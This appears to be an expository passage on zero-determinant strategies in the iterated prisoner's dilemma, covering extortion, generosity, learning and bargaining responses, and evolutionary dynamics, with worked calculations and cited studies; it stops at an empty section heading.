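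Suppose X wants to hold Y's score at some value K. Y gets 3 or 5 when X cooperates, and 0 or 1 when X defects. By Ueda's test, X can enforce any K from 1 to 3, which is the range from P to R. Strategies that do this are called equalizers, and Chen, Wang and Fu (2022), in *The Geometry of Zero-Determinant Strategies*, credit their discovery to earlier work. X may choose p1 close to 1 and p4 close to 0, and then needs

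p2 = 2p1 − 1 − p4 and p3 = (1 − p1 + 3p4)/2.

For example, the strategy (0.8, 0.4, 0.4, 0.2) holds Y's average score at exactly 2. If Y always cooperates, X cooperates in two thirds of rounds, and Y gets 3 in those rounds and 0 in the rest. If Y always defects, X cooperates in a quarter of rounds, and Y gets 5 in those rounds and 1 in the rest. Y averages 2 in both cases. Press and Dyson point out that X could also change the fixed score slowly, raising it when Y's last thousand moves show some arbitrary pattern, and so train Y to produce that pattern.

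X cannot fix its own score in this way. X scores at most 1 if Y always defects and at least 3 if Y always cooperates, so no strategy can guarantee X the same score against every opponent. With the equalizer above, X scores 0.75 in the first case and 3.67 in the second.

### Building a three-to-one extortioner

An extortioner X wants its gain over the mutual-defection payoff to be χ times Y's, so that sX − 1 = χ(sY − 1). To do this, X must hold its own gain minus χ times Y's gain at zero. This difference is never negative when X defects and never positive when X cooperates, so X can enforce any χ of 1 or more. Here is the calculation for χ = 3.

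| Last outcome | X's gain | Y's gain | X's gain − 3 × Y's gain | Chance that X cooperates next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 2 | 2 | −4 | 1 − 4/26 = 11/13 |
| CD | −1 | 4 | −13 | 1 − 13/26 = 1/2 |
| DC | 4 | −1 | 7 | 0 + 7/26 = 7/26 |
| DD | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

X starts by planning to repeat its last move, then adjusts its probability of cooperating by the fourth column divided by 26. After mutual cooperation, X is behind on its three-to-one target, so it becomes a little less cooperative. After Y exploits it, X is much further behind and reduces its cooperation more. After X exploits Y, it is ahead of its target, so it sometimes cooperates to give Y something back.

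The general formula for these payoffs is

(1 − 2φ(χ − 1), 1 − φ(4χ + 1), φ(χ + 4), 0),

where φ is a positive number no larger than 1/(4χ + 1). It sets how strongly X reacts to each outcome, and does not affect which line X enforces. Press and Dyson took the midpoint of the allowed range, which for χ = 3 is 1/26.

Against a partner who always cooperates, X's rate of cooperation c must satisfy c = (11/13)c + (7/26)(1 − c), so c = 7/11. X therefore scores 3 × 7/11 + 5 × 4/11, or about 3.73, and Y scores 3 × 7/11, or about 1.91. Against a partner who tosses a coin each round, the scores fall on the same line, at 2.56 for X and 1.52 for Y.

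For other values of χ, the scores against a full cooperator are

sX = (2 + 13χ)/(2 + 3χ) and sY = (12 + 3χ)/(2 + 3χ).

X's score stays below 13/3 (about 4.33) however large χ becomes, while Y's score falls toward 1, where Y would gain nothing by cooperating. Extortion also lowers the players' combined score per round, from 6 when χ is 1 to about 5.64 when χ is 3 and about 5.53 when χ is 5.

### When two such players meet

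Setting χ to 1 makes the two scores equal. With φ = 1/5, the formula then gives (1, 0, 1, 0), which is tit-for-tat, so tit-for-tat is a zero-determinant strategy. Press and Dyson suggest that this may have led people to think that any enforced link between scores had to be fair.

If X and Y both extort with χ = 3, X's gain over P must be three times Y's, and Y's must be three times X's. Each gain must then be nine times itself, so both gains are zero and both players score P. Neither strategy ever cooperates after mutual defection, so once the players reach it they stay there. An extortioner also scores only P against tit-for-tat, because tit-for-tat makes the two scores equal, and equal gains can be in a three-to-one ratio only if both are zero.

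Two tit-for-tat players enforce the same line, so their strategies alone do not determine where on it they end up. Their opening moves determine whether they cooperate forever, defect forever or take turns defecting. In such cases D(1) is also zero, so the formula D(f)/D(1) is undefined. The discussion below Shulman (2012), in *Zero-Determinant Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, examines this gap in the original derivation. The argument from X's rate of cooperation closes the gap because it never divides by a determinant.

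### A partner who climbs toward a higher score

An extortioner gets its 3.73 only if Y cooperates fully, and nothing so far explains why Y would. Press and Dyson considered a partner who is a naive learner, which they call an "evolutionary" player. It repeatedly makes small changes to its four probabilities in directions that raise its own score, without considering X's strategy or score.

Suppose Y starts by always defecting against an extortioner X with χ = 5. If Y cooperates once after mutual defection, it loses 1 in that round. X may respond by cooperating, which lets Y earn 5 instead of 1 for a while. These later gains average 36/21, or about 1.71, which is more than the 1 Y lost, so Y has a reason to cooperate more often.

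In Press and Dyson's numerical experiment, X kept to an extortionate strategy with χ = 5 while Y changed its own strategy in small steps to raise its score. They plotted ten runs, which differed in how easily Y could change each of its probabilities. Every run ended at the highest scores X's strategy allows, about 3.94 for X and 1.59 for Y, as did many more runs that they did not plot. Both players started at 1, the score for mutual defection, so Y's changes raised its own score by 0.59 and X's by 2.94, five times as much.

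They did not prove that a climbing path to the top always exists. Even that proof would have left X uncertain, because Y might take a different path and stop at a lower peak. Chen and Zinger (2014), in *The Robustness of Zero-Determinant Strategies in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, settled both questions for games with 2P < S + T < 2R, which include the usual payoffs. They proved that, against any zero-determinant strategy that makes the two scores rise together, every path of steady improvement leads to the maximum, provided that Y doesn't stop early or slow down forever. There are no lower peaks because Y never lowers its score by raising any of its four cooperation probabilities.

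Learners can get stuck in mutual defection when the condition on the payoffs doesn't hold. Mirani and McAvoy (2021), in *Payoff landscapes and the robustness of selfish optimization in iterated games*, tried T = 5, R = 4, P = 3 and S = 0, where S + T is less than 2P. If both players are defecting and Y cooperates once, Y loses 3 and gets back only 2, even if X is fair and returns the favour once on average. Mirani and McAvoy ran learners from 100 random starting points against each of 100 zero-determinant strategies. Against every strategy, some learners got stuck in mutual defection, about 15 percent on average.

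With the usual payoffs, learners can also get stuck if X's strategy is not zero-determinant. Against the strategy (0.997, 0.005, 0.018, 0.015), about 61 percent of starting points led to constant defection and a score of 1.06, although the learner could have earned 2.57 by cooperating. So X can't rely on a naive learner to find its best reply to every strategy that rewards cooperation.

### The generous counterpart

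Press and Dyson measured both players' gains from P. Measuring losses from R instead produces generous strategies, which Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, contrast with extortion. X now enforces

3 − sX = χ(3 − sY),

so that whenever the pair falls short of full cooperation, X's loss is χ times Y's. *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2012) uses the name "complier" for strategies of this kind.

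X can't enforce a generous split just by claiming a smaller share of the gains over P. To hold its own gain to half of Y's, for instance, X would have to keep its gain minus half of Y's at zero. When X cooperates, that difference is positive if Y cooperates and negative if Y defects, so it fails Ueda's test.

Chen and colleagues cover both families with one formula, which works like the calculation for the three-to-one extortioner. X picks a baseline O anywhere from P to R. Its chance of cooperating next starts at 1 if it has just cooperated and at 0 if it has just defected, and X then adds

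φ × [(X's last payoff − O) − χ × (Y's last payoff − O)].

If φ is small enough to keep all four chances between 0 and 1, this enforces sX − O = χ(sY − O). Setting O to P gives extortion and setting it to R gives generosity. As χ grows without limit, the strategy approaches an equalizer that holds Y at O.

For χ = 2, Shulman's version of the generous strategy is (1, 1/8, 1, 1/4). X always cooperates after Y cooperates, cooperates with probability 1/8 after only Y defects, and cooperates with probability 1/4 after both defect. The table compares this strategy with the three-to-one extortioner, with the strategy's own score first in each pair.

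| Partner | Extortioner, χ = 3 | Generous strategy, χ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 3.73 and 1.91 | 3 and 3 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 and 1 | 3 and 3 |
| Tosses a coin | 2.56 and 1.52 | 2.12 and 2.56 |
| Always defects | 1 and 1 | 0.78 and 1.89 |

Against the constant defector, the generous player scores 2.22 less than 3 and the defector scores 1.11 less. The defector would still score highest by switching to cooperation, and Chen and Zinger's theorem means that a naive learner will end up cooperating. X can therefore lead a partner who cares only about its own score to a fair and efficient outcome. If the extortioner and the generous player in the table meet, their two lines cross where the extortioner scores 2.2 and the generous player scores 1.4.

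### Longer memories

Press and Dyson proved that Y can't escape by remembering more than X does, as long as X keeps its strategy fixed. Suppose Y uses the last thousand rounds to choose each move. For each of the four possible outcomes of a round, we can calculate how often Y cooperates in the next round, over the whole game. A memory-one player with those four frequencies would produce the same scores, because X responds only to the last round, so Y's use of older history affects X no differently from random choice. Changing strategy from move to move doesn't help Y either, for a similar reason.

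Despite this result, memory can still help Y work out what X is doing and find the best point on X's line. It can also matter if X might change its strategy in response to Y. Press and Dyson compare that case to an ultimatum, which Y may refuse in the hope of better terms. Stewart and Plotkin add that the result covers only the scores of this pair. In a population, Y's success also depends on how well it does against players like itself, which a longer memory can change.

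### Games that may end

The derivation assumes an endless game in which every round counts equally. Ichinose and Masuda (2018), in *Zero-determinant strategies in finitely repeated games*, worked out what happens when another round follows only with probability δ. Equalizers exist when

δ ≥ the larger of (T − R)/(T − P) and (P − S)/(R − S),

which is 1/2 with the usual payoffs. Extortionate and generous strategies require δ to be strictly above the same threshold. These results also hold against partners with longer memories.

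Opening moves now affect the average, so an extortioner has to open with a defection, because a constant defector would otherwise finish ahead of it. A generous player has to open with cooperation. Shorter games also rule out mild extortion. With the usual payoffs, the lowest enforceable χ is about 1.03 at δ = 0.99, 1.31 at δ = 0.9, 2.25 at δ = 0.75 and 6 at δ = 0.6. Part of the reason is the opening defection. Against a partner who always cooperates, even if X cooperates from the second round on, its gain is 4 − 2δ and Y's is 3δ − 1. The ratio is 3.5 at δ = 0.6, so X cannot enforce a lower χ there.

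X can enforce the three-to-one split if δ is at least 9/13, about 0.69. At δ = 0.9, X can do so by defecting in the first round and then using (8/9, 7/18, 7/18, 0). This fixes the ratio between expected gains, but the scores in any single match can differ from it by chance.

### Errors and larger groups

X can still enforce the split if Y sometimes makes the wrong move by accident, because X's strategy works against any behaviour by Y. But X's own mistakes rule out strict extortion, which requires X never to cooperate after mutual defection. A player who errs in one move out of a hundred will sometimes do so.

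Such a player can still enforce a three-to-one line, but its baseline must be slightly above P. With φ = 1/26, the baseline is 1.13 by Chen and colleagues' formula. Against a constant defector, X then averages 0.98 and the defector 1.08, so X can no longer be sure of scoring at least as much as its partner. A generous player has the same difficulty after rounds of mutual cooperation, because it can't guarantee cooperation every time. Ueda's 2023 review of the literature reports that the range of enforceable lines also shrinks when players observe each other's moves imperfectly.

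Zero-determinant strategies also exist in games with more than two players, but one player's moves then have less influence. In one such game, each of N people decides whether to pay 1 into a fund, which multiplies the money by r and divides it equally among everyone. By Ueda's test, one member can fix the total earnings of the others only if r is at most N/(N − 2). This limit is 3 with three players, which covers every case in which contributing is a dilemma, but only 1.25 with ten. If several members use such strategies at once, the relations they try to enforce must be compatible.

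### Does extortion beat tit-for-tat?

Press and Dyson's title refers to strategies that "dominate any evolutionary opponent", and some early coverage went further and claimed that selfishness had beaten tit-for-tat. Shulman, a mathematician who called the discovery astounding, objected to this reading. Tit-for-tat won Axelrod's tournaments on total points, whereas an extortioner is good at outscoring one particular partner, especially one who adapts.

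Shulman cites a tournament that Stewart and Plotkin ran with about twenty strategies. An extortioner with χ = 2 came second in matches won but second to last in total points. Constant defection won the most matches and scored the fewest points. A generous zero-determinant strategy did about one percentage point better than generous tit-for-tat, which did about five points better than plain tit-for-tat. One tournament with a hand-picked field can't rank strategies in general, but it shows that a strategy can win many matches and still earn few points.

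The objection is persuasive against the extortionate strategies, but not against the whole zero-determinant family. "Dominate" is also misleading if read technically, because a dominant strategy does at least as well as any alternative against every opponent. Always-defect outscores the extortioner against a full cooperator, and a simple cooperator earns 3 against tit-for-tat, while the extortioner earns 1. An extortioner does well when the partner adapts and the extortioner does not. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (2012) makes a related point about populations, where extortioners also have to play one another.

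## Whether to give in to extortion

An extortioner gets its large share only if its partner cooperates, and the partner can refuse. Press and Dyson argued that the partner's best reply depends on what it believes about the extortioner. A naive learner faces no dilemma, because cooperating more always raises its score. A player with what they call a theory of mind knows that the extortioner could switch strategies. That player has a reason to refuse, because the extortioner may then offer better terms.

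### An ultimatum with many rounds

In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to divide a sum of money, and a responder accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, neither player gets anything. A responder who cares only about money should accept any positive amount, but people often turn down offers they consider unfair.

The victim of an extortioner with χ = 3 has a similar choice. It can cooperate and get about 1.91 a round while the extortioner gets 3.73, or defect and leave both with 1. If it refuses to cooperate, it therefore loses about 0.91 a round and the extortioner loses about 2.73. The extortioner always loses χ times as much as the victim, and the victim loses less by refusing a greedier demand. At χ = 10, the victim loses only 0.31 a round and the extortioner 3.13. *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski,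 2014) reports an experiment in which people did hold back from full cooperation, and the extortioner lost more as a result than they did.

An ordinary ultimatum ends with the responder's answer, but here the victim can refuse for a while and see whether the extortioner gives way. Suppose the victim defects for n rounds, after which the extortioner agrees to a fair split of 3 each. The victim's average payoff is then 1 + 2δⁿ, compared with 21/11 (about 1.91) for giving in at once. Holding out pays when

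δⁿ ≥ 5/11.

The extortioner must therefore give way within about 78 rounds at δ = 0.99, and within 7 at δ = 0.9.

The victim can't be sure that holding out will work. Suppose it plans to hold out for 20 rounds and then give in if the extortioner hasn't offered a fair split. At δ = 0.99, this plan is worthwhile if its chance of success is at least 19 percent. A 40-round plan needs a chance of at least 41 percent.

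The extortioner faces a similar choice between settling for 3 a round now and accepting 1 a round in the hope of getting 3.73 later. At δ = 0.99, waiting is worthwhile only if the victim gives in within about 30 rounds. For an equally patient victim, holding out can be worthwhile for more than twice as long.

None of this helps if the extortioner never revises its strategy. The victim then loses 0.91 a round by refusing and gains nothing in return. Press and Dyson describe such an extortioner as having "gone to lunch", and they recommend doing this against a naive learner. Against a partner with a theory of mind, they advise the extortioner to watch for signs of refusal and consider lowering χ, perhaps to 1.

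### How a learner adapts to a fixed extortioner

Every adapting path, or path of steady improvement, takes a naive learner to the highest score that a fixed extortioner allows. Chen and Zinger proved this by examining the slope of the learner's score with respect to each of its four cooperation probabilities. Apart from a positive multiplier, each slope is a product of factors that vary linearly with each of the other three probabilities. Such a factor takes its lowest and highest values where each of those probabilities is 0 or 1, so Chen and Zinger had to check only eight cases per factor. They found that no slope is ever negative.

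Against an extortioner, the learner stops changing its strategy once it always cooperates after a round in which it cooperated, whatever the extortioner did. It need not be an unconditional cooperator, because it no longer defects and so its responses after its own defections can take any value. Unused responses of this kind allow neutral drift in populations.

*Adapting paths against zero-determinant strategies in repeated prisoner's dilemma games* (Miyagawa, Mamiya and Ichinose, 2022) extends the proof to games in which later rounds count for less. The learner now also chooses how likely it is to cooperate in the first round, and raising this probability can lower its score. But once the other probabilities have risen as far as they can, cooperating in the first round also raises its score. Every path therefore still ends in full cooperation, for any discount factor δ at which the extortioner's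 strategy exists.

### Unbending strategies

These proofs assume that the extortioner stays fixed while its partner adapts. Chen and Fu (2023), in *Outlearning extortioners*, reversed the roles. They looked for fixed strategies that make an adapting extortioner regret its greed, and called them unbending. An unbending strategy is a memory-one strategy that meets two conditions against every extortioner:

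- Neither player's score depends on φ, which sets how strongly the extortioner reacts to each outcome.
- The extortioner's own score falls whenever it raises χ.

An extortioner that wants the highest score must then lower χ toward 1, where both players earn the same. The generous strategy with χ = 2 from the previous section is unbending. When it meets an extortioner, each player enforces its own straight line, and the scores settle where the two lines cross. With the usual payoffs, the extortioner's score is

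(4χ − 1)/(2χ − 1),

where χ is the extortioner's factor. This falls from 3 toward 2 as χ rises.

Another example is PSO Gambler, which was found by a machine search for high-scoring strategies. Its four probabilities are about (1, 0.52, 0, 0.12). Each pair in the table lists the extortioner's score first. The scores are calculated for long games with the usual payoffs. The row for χ = 1 shows the limit as the extortioner becomes fair.

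| Extortioner's χ | Against always-cooperate | Against the generous strategy | Against PSO Gambler |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 and 3 | 3 and 3 | 3 and 3 |
| 1.5 | 3.31 and 2.54 | 2.50 and 2.00 | 2.14 and 1.76 |
| 2 | 3.50 and 2.25 | 2.33 and 1.67 | 1.99 and 1.50 |
| 3 | 3.73 and 1.91 | 2.20 and 1.40 | 1.91 and 1.30 |
| 10 | 4.13 and 1.31 | 2.05 and 1.11 | 1.84 and 1.08 |

Greed raises the extortioner's score against a partner who always cooperates and lowers it against the other two. The unbending players still earn less than the extortioner as long as χ is above 1, but they influence it by lowering its score.

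Chen and Fu found that many familiar strategies are unbending, including every zero-determinant strategy with χ above 1 and a baseline above P, not only the fully generous ones. Tit-for-tat is a borderline case. Every extortioner scores 1 against it, however large χ is, so making small changes to χ doesn't reveal that fairness would score higher. Win-stay-lose-shift is unbending only when S + T is less than 2P. With the usual payoffs, an extortioner's score against it rises with χ, from 2 toward 2.67.

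A player loses less by being unbending than by always defecting. Against an extortioner with χ = 3, the generous player earns 0.51 a round less than it would by giving in, compared with 0.91 less for a constant defector. At δ = 0.99, the generous player can wait roughly 110 rounds for a fair split without losing overall, compared with 78 for the constant defector. But if the extortioner never adapts, the generous player does worse by waiting than by giving in.

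### When the other player can do more than extort

An adapting player might also try strategies that are not extortionate. In *Steering control of payoff-maximizing players in adaptive learning dynamics* (2023), Chen and Fu studied the donation game with a learner that responds only to its partner's last move. Unbending zero-determinant strategies always lead this learner to cooperate fully, but other unbending strategies, including relatives of PSO Gambler, sometimes do not.

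In one of their examples, cooperation costs 1 and gives the other player 4, and the fixed player uses (1, 3/4, 0, 5/16). Suppose the learner never cooperates after a defection and adjusts only its chance of cooperating after cooperation. If this chance starts above 1/7, the learner climbs to full cooperation, and both players earn 3. If it starts below 1/7, the learner drifts down to constant defection. It then averages about 2.22, while the fixed player loses about 0.56 a round and would do better by defecting. Extortioners of this type all start above 1/4, so the fixed player's strategy reforms them, but it can fail against more hostile players.

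Extortion is also hard to recognise, because a player sees only moves and payoffs. However, *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2019) reports a tournament of 204 strategies in which sophisticated entries recognised extortion and adapted to it. The best performers cooperated with strong opponents and exploited weak ones, which no memory-one strategy can do. Recognising extortion therefore doesn't guarantee fairness toward everyone.

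Chen and Fu also let both players adapt, at different speeds. In their simulations, unbending players could bring about fair cooperation even when they learned quickly, as long as they stayed partly unbending. But a player that follows its own immediate payoff has a reason to give in. Against a fixed extortioner with χ = 3, the generous player can raise its score from 1.40 to 1.91 by doing so. A quick learner can therefore end up with worse terms than a slow one.

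### A contest to commit

A player with a fixed strategy can shape what the other learns, so both would like to be the fixed player. Suppose that, before play begins, each player either commits to extortion with χ = 3 or decides to cooperate fully. The payoffs are as follows, with the row player's first.

| | Other commits | Other cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| **Commits** | 1 and 1 | 3.73 and 1.91 |
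| **Cooperates** | 1.91 and 3.73 | 3 and 3 |

Game theorists call this pattern chicken, after the contest in which two drivers speed toward each other and the one who swerves loses face. In two of its equilibria, one player commits and the other gives in. In the third, each commits with probability 4/9, so the players average a payoff of about 2.5 and end up in mutual defection about one time in five. Both players are rational in all three equilibria, but none guarantees a fair outcome.

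In *On "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent"* (2012), a discussion on the website Edge, Press proposed a treaty as an alternative to extortion for two players who both understand zero-determinant strategies. Each player fixes the other's score at the mutual-cooperation payoff. With the usual payoffs, the strategy (1, 1/2, 3/4, 1/2) does this. Neither player can raise its own score by breaking the treaty, and each can punish a breach by lowering the other's score.

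The treaty is an equilibrium, but a weak one, because a player whose score is fixed loses nothing by breaking it unless the other player responds. The players could also fix any other pair of scores between 1 and 3 in the same way. A player who expects to get 3.73 by extortion has no reason to agree to the treaty.

### What a reputation can guarantee

If commitment is valuable, perhaps a player can gain by acting as though it were committed until others believe it. *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1989) gives the classic result. One long-lived player faces a series of opponents who each play once and know everything that happened before. The opponents give some probability, however small, to the long-lived player being a type that always makes the move the player would most like to commit to. The payoff from that commitment is called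 the Stackelberg payoff. When both sides move at the same time, a patient enough player gets at least nearly this payoff in every Nash equilibrium.

*Reputations in Repeated Games* (Mailath and Samuelson, 2013) explains the theorem with a firm that chooses high or low effort and customers who choose a customised or standard product. The firm earns 2 from high effort and a customised product, and 1 from low effort and a standard one. Low effort earns the firm 1 more than high effort, whatever the customer buys. Customers want the customised product only if they think high effort is at least as likely as low.

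Suppose customers think there is a 1 percent chance that the firm is committed to always making a high effort. Each time a customer expects high effort with a probability of no more than one half and then sees it, Bayes' rule at least doubles the probability that the firm is committed. After this has happened six times, that probability is at least 64 percent, so later customers buy the customised product. A firm that always makes a high effort thus loses at most six sales of that product. Even if those rounds come first and earn it nothing, it averages about 1.88 at δ = 0.99. No equilibrium can give the firm less, because it could always make a high effort instead.

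This argument doesn't show that an extortioner will get the payoff of 3.73. In the prisoner's dilemma, an opponent who plays only once defects whatever it expects the other player to do, so the best single move to commit to is defection. The theorem then guarantees only P, which a player can get anyway. Extortion works by using later rounds to reward cooperation, so its victim has to care about those rounds.

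Long-lived victims cause a different problem, because they may be certain that an opponent will keep making the same move and still be afraid that the best reply will trigger a punishment. Mailath and Samuelson illustrate this with a game in which both players could earn 10 a round. Player 2 thinks there is a 10 percent chance that player 1 is an "enforcer", who punishes any departure from an odd pattern of play. Following the pattern earns player 2 about 9.5 a round, while departing from it earns at most 9.1 on average, so player 2 follows it. With one choice of payoffs, this leaves player 1 with only 1.5, even though player 2 correctly predicts player 1's every move.

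Reputation results get weaker as the players become more alike in patience. Mailath and Samuelson point out that it is usually impossible for both players to get their Stackelberg payoffs. Likewise, two extortioners can't both average 3.73 when the most they can earn together is 6. Reputations are weaker still when victims can leave. *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024) shows that when players' actions affect whether the game ends for good, a reputation can be worthless even to a patient player whose every move is visible.

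### When either side might be obstinate

Bargaining theory is more definite about who should give way. Roger Myerson studied two bargainers, one of whom has a small chance of being a type that always insists on a certain share. According to the survey *Reputational bargaining*, that player gets close to that share or more if both are patient, even if it loses more from delay than the other player does. Myerson's result therefore favours the extortioner if only the extortioner might be this type.

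*Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000) models bargaining in which either side may be obstinate. Ordinary players can imitate obstinate ones, and each then waits for the other to give in. When the players can make offers frequently, the equilibrium is unique and involves wasteful delay, which disappears as obstinate types become rare. If there are obstinate types with many different demands, the players' shares also become inversely proportional to how heavily they discount the future. Equally patient players get equal shares, and a player who discounts twice as heavily as the other gets a third.

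To apply their reasoning to the extortion example, suppose the victim insists on 3 each, the extortioner insists on its three-to-one split, and both earn 1 a round until someone gives in for good. Each player's chance of giving in must leave the other willing to wait. At δ = 0.99, that chance is about 2.75 percent a round on an ordinary victim's side and 0.83 percent on the extortioner's.

The victim's higher rate of giving in strengthens the victim's position. Because ordinary victims would give in sooner, a victim who keeps refusing quickly comes to seem obstinate. If each side starts with a 1 percent chance of being obstinate, the extortioner must give in immediately with a probability of about 96 percent for the two sides' beliefs to stay consistent. If each side starts with a 0.1 percent chance, that probability rises to about 99 percent.

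This advantage depends on what the victim believes. If the victim thinks there is an even chance that the extortioner can't change its strategy, and the victim's own chance of being obstinate is still 1 percent, the victim gives in immediately about 90 percent of the time. This fits with *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, which found that people cooperated more with an extortionate program when they knew it was a program and had 500 rounds to learn. *Bargaining and reputation* (Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer, 2015) tested Abreu and Gul's model in the laboratory and found that people do imitate obstinate types.

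The calculation also assumes that whoever gives in can't go back on it. Dilip Abreu and David Pearce made this assumption explicit in a 2007 model, in which players earn payoffs from a repeated game while they bargain and can sign binding contracts about future play. As obstinate types become rare, the players' payoffs approach the solution that John Nash proposed for bargaining with threats. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player threatens to defect, and both end up with 3. This is the strongest theoretical case for a fair outcome between rational players, but it requires enforceable contracts and a wide range of possible obstinate types on both sides. The ordinary repeated game has no such contracts, so an extortioner that has agreed to a fair split can start extorting again.

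### Learning by Bayes' rule

Rational players might reach a fair outcome just by learning about each other. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who start with beliefs about each other's strategies, update them by Bayes' rule, and choose the best plan given those beliefs. In 1993 they proved that such players eventually predict each other's moves accurately, and that their play comes close to that of a Nash equilibrium. The key assumption is that each player's initial beliefs give some probability to everything that could actually happen. This holds if each player gives some probability to the strategy the other really uses, a condition Kalai and Lehrer call a grain of truth.

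John Nachbar objected in 1997 that this assumption is hard to meet, because each player's strategy is a best reply to its own beliefs and may be one the other player never considered. Suppose A thinks that B uses either tit-for-tat or always-defect, while B is almost sure that A uses tit-for-two-tats, which ignores single defections. B's best plan is to alternate between defecting and cooperating, starting with a defection. B's first move rules out tit-for-tat and its second rules out always-defect, so after two rounds A has no hypothesis left to update.

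Nachbar proved that, in many repeated games, players with broad beliefs of a certain natural kind can't both learn to predict each other and choose best replies. His argument works most directly in games where an opponent can exploit a predictable player. It doesn't carry over directly to the prisoner's dilemma, where a constant defector is perfectly predictable and still gets at least P. But the example of A and B shows that beliefs can fail in this game too.

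Even when the assumption holds, the players' initial beliefs determine which equilibrium they reach. Suppose each thinks the other uses either always-defect or grim trigger, which cooperates until the other player defects and then defects forever. At δ = 0.99, opening with cooperation rather than defection earns 196 more points over the whole game against grim trigger and 1 fewer against always-defect. Each player therefore opens with cooperation if it gives grim trigger a probability of at least 1 in 197. If both do, they cooperate forever. If both give it a lower probability, they defect forever, and each round confirms their beliefs.

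Beliefs can sustain an unfair bargain in the same way. In the plan described earlier, A defects every other round, B always cooperates, and any departure leads to permanent defection. If each player starts out confident that the other will follow this plan, A averages 4 and B averages 1.5. Their predictions are correct from the first round, so updating by Bayes' rule doesn't lead either of them to change.

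## Extortion and generosity in evolving populations

When two players only ever meet each other, an unfair bargain can last as long as their beliefs support it. In a population, players meet many partners and copy whoever earns more. An extortioner who does well gains imitators, but extortioners earn only P, the payoff for mutual defection, from one another.

### Winning matches and losing ground

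The table shows the average payoff to the strategy on the left in long games with the usual payoffs. It covers the earlier extortioner with χ = 3, the generous strategy with χ = 2 and the two unconditional strategies.

| Payoff to | against extortioner | against always-cooperate | against always-defect | against generous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extortioner | 1 | 3.73 | 1 | 2.20 |
| Always-cooperate | 1.91 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
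| Always-defect | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1.89 |
| Generous | 1.40 | 3 | 0.78 | 3 |

The extortioner never scores less than its partner, and it beats the generous player by 2.20 to 1.40. However, in a large population where a share x are extortioners and the rest are generous players, an extortioner averages x + 2.2(1 − x) and a generous player averages 1.4x + 3(1 − x). The generous player's average is higher by 0.8 − 0.4x, which is positive for every x, so generous players take over the population.

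Extortioners can coexist with unconditional cooperators because each type scores higher than the other when it is rare. A few cooperators among extortioners average 1.91 while the extortioners average 1, and a few extortioners among cooperators average 3.73 while the cooperators average 3. The mixture settles at four ninths extortioners, with everyone averaging about 2.5. A defector would average 3.2, so defectors can invade.

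In a population of generous players, a rare extortioner earns 2.20 and a rare defector 1.89, both less than the 3 that everyone else earns. However, the population is vulnerable because always-cooperate can spread through neutral drift. Once that strategy exceeds 5/14 of the population, a rare defector earns more than the other players.

### Control over a partner is not enough

Christoph Adami and Arend Hintze, in *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything*, worked mainly with equalizers. Their example, (0.99, 0.97, 0.02, 0.01), holds every partner, including copies of itself, to a score of 2, so a newcomer among equalizers earns the same 2 as everyone else. The outcome then depends on whether equalizers earn more from the newcomers than the newcomers earn from each other.

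The equalizer beats win-stay-lose-shift by 2.45 to 2 in each match, but two win-stay-lose-shift players earn 3 each, so their strategy displaces the equalizer. Always-defect displaces it too, because the equalizer earns 0.75 against a defector and defectors earn 1 among themselves. The equalizer does increase its share of the population against always-cooperate, from which it earns 3.67. In simulations with 1,024 players, win-stay-lose-shift took over whether the equalizer began with 40 or 60 percent of the population.

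Adami and Hintze then allowed mutation, starting 40 populations with the equalizer and giving each of a player's probabilities a 1 percent chance of changing when the player reproduced. The populations evolved toward a forgiving strategy, (0.935, 0.229, 0.266, 0.42), even though the equalizer can beat that strategy without mutation. An equalizer's four probabilities must satisfy an exact relation. A random change to one of them usually breaks that relation, so mutation keeps producing players who no longer control their partners' scores.

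Extortioners are easier still to displace, because any newcomer who earns more than 1 from them has a direct advantage.

### Extortion as a step out of defection

Neither always-cooperate nor the generous strategy can invade a population of defectors, because they earn 0 and 0.78 there while defectors earn 1. An extortioner also earns 1, so it can spread by neutral drift. Once extortioners exceed 5/14 of the population (about 36 percent), generous players earn more than 1 and begin to spread. They then displace the extortioners.

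Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund found the same sequence with win-stay-lose-shift in the generous role. In *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, they simulated the donation game with a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1. When players could choose only between always-defect and win-stay-lose-shift, they mostly defected, whatever the population size. With these payoffs, win-stay-lose-shift earns more than always-defect only once more than half the population uses it. Adding an extortioner with χ = 2 let win-stay-lose-shift prevail in large enough populations, though extortion was never the most common strategy. Adding tit-for-tat instead had the same effect, so cooperation did not depend on extortion to get started.

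Hilbe, Nowak and Traulsen (2013), in *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance*, followed populations that change in very small steps. In sufficiently large populations, extortion was again a passing stage between selfish strategies and "compliant" ones, which never outscore their partners. Compliance did not last either, and the populations cycled.

### Small populations

In a very small population, a player can get ahead by holding others down. Suppose one newcomer joins a population of extortioners, making N players in all, and gains an amount g over P from each of them. Each extortioner gains χg from its match with the newcomer and nothing from its other N − 2 matches. Averaged over N − 1 matches, that is χg/(N − 1). The newcomer is ahead when

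g > χg/(N − 1), that is, when N > 1 + χ.

For χ = 3, a lone generous player gets a lower payoff than the extortioners in a population of three, the same payoff in a population of four and a higher payoff in any larger population. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund give the same threshold for win-stay-lose-shift.

In further simulations, mutants could have any memory-one strategy. Selection favoured extortion only in populations of up to about ten, which stayed near extortionate strategies longer than they would have if payoffs had no effect. In larger populations, strategies resembling win-stay-lose-shift were more common and average payoffs were higher.

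### Two populations that adapt at different speeds

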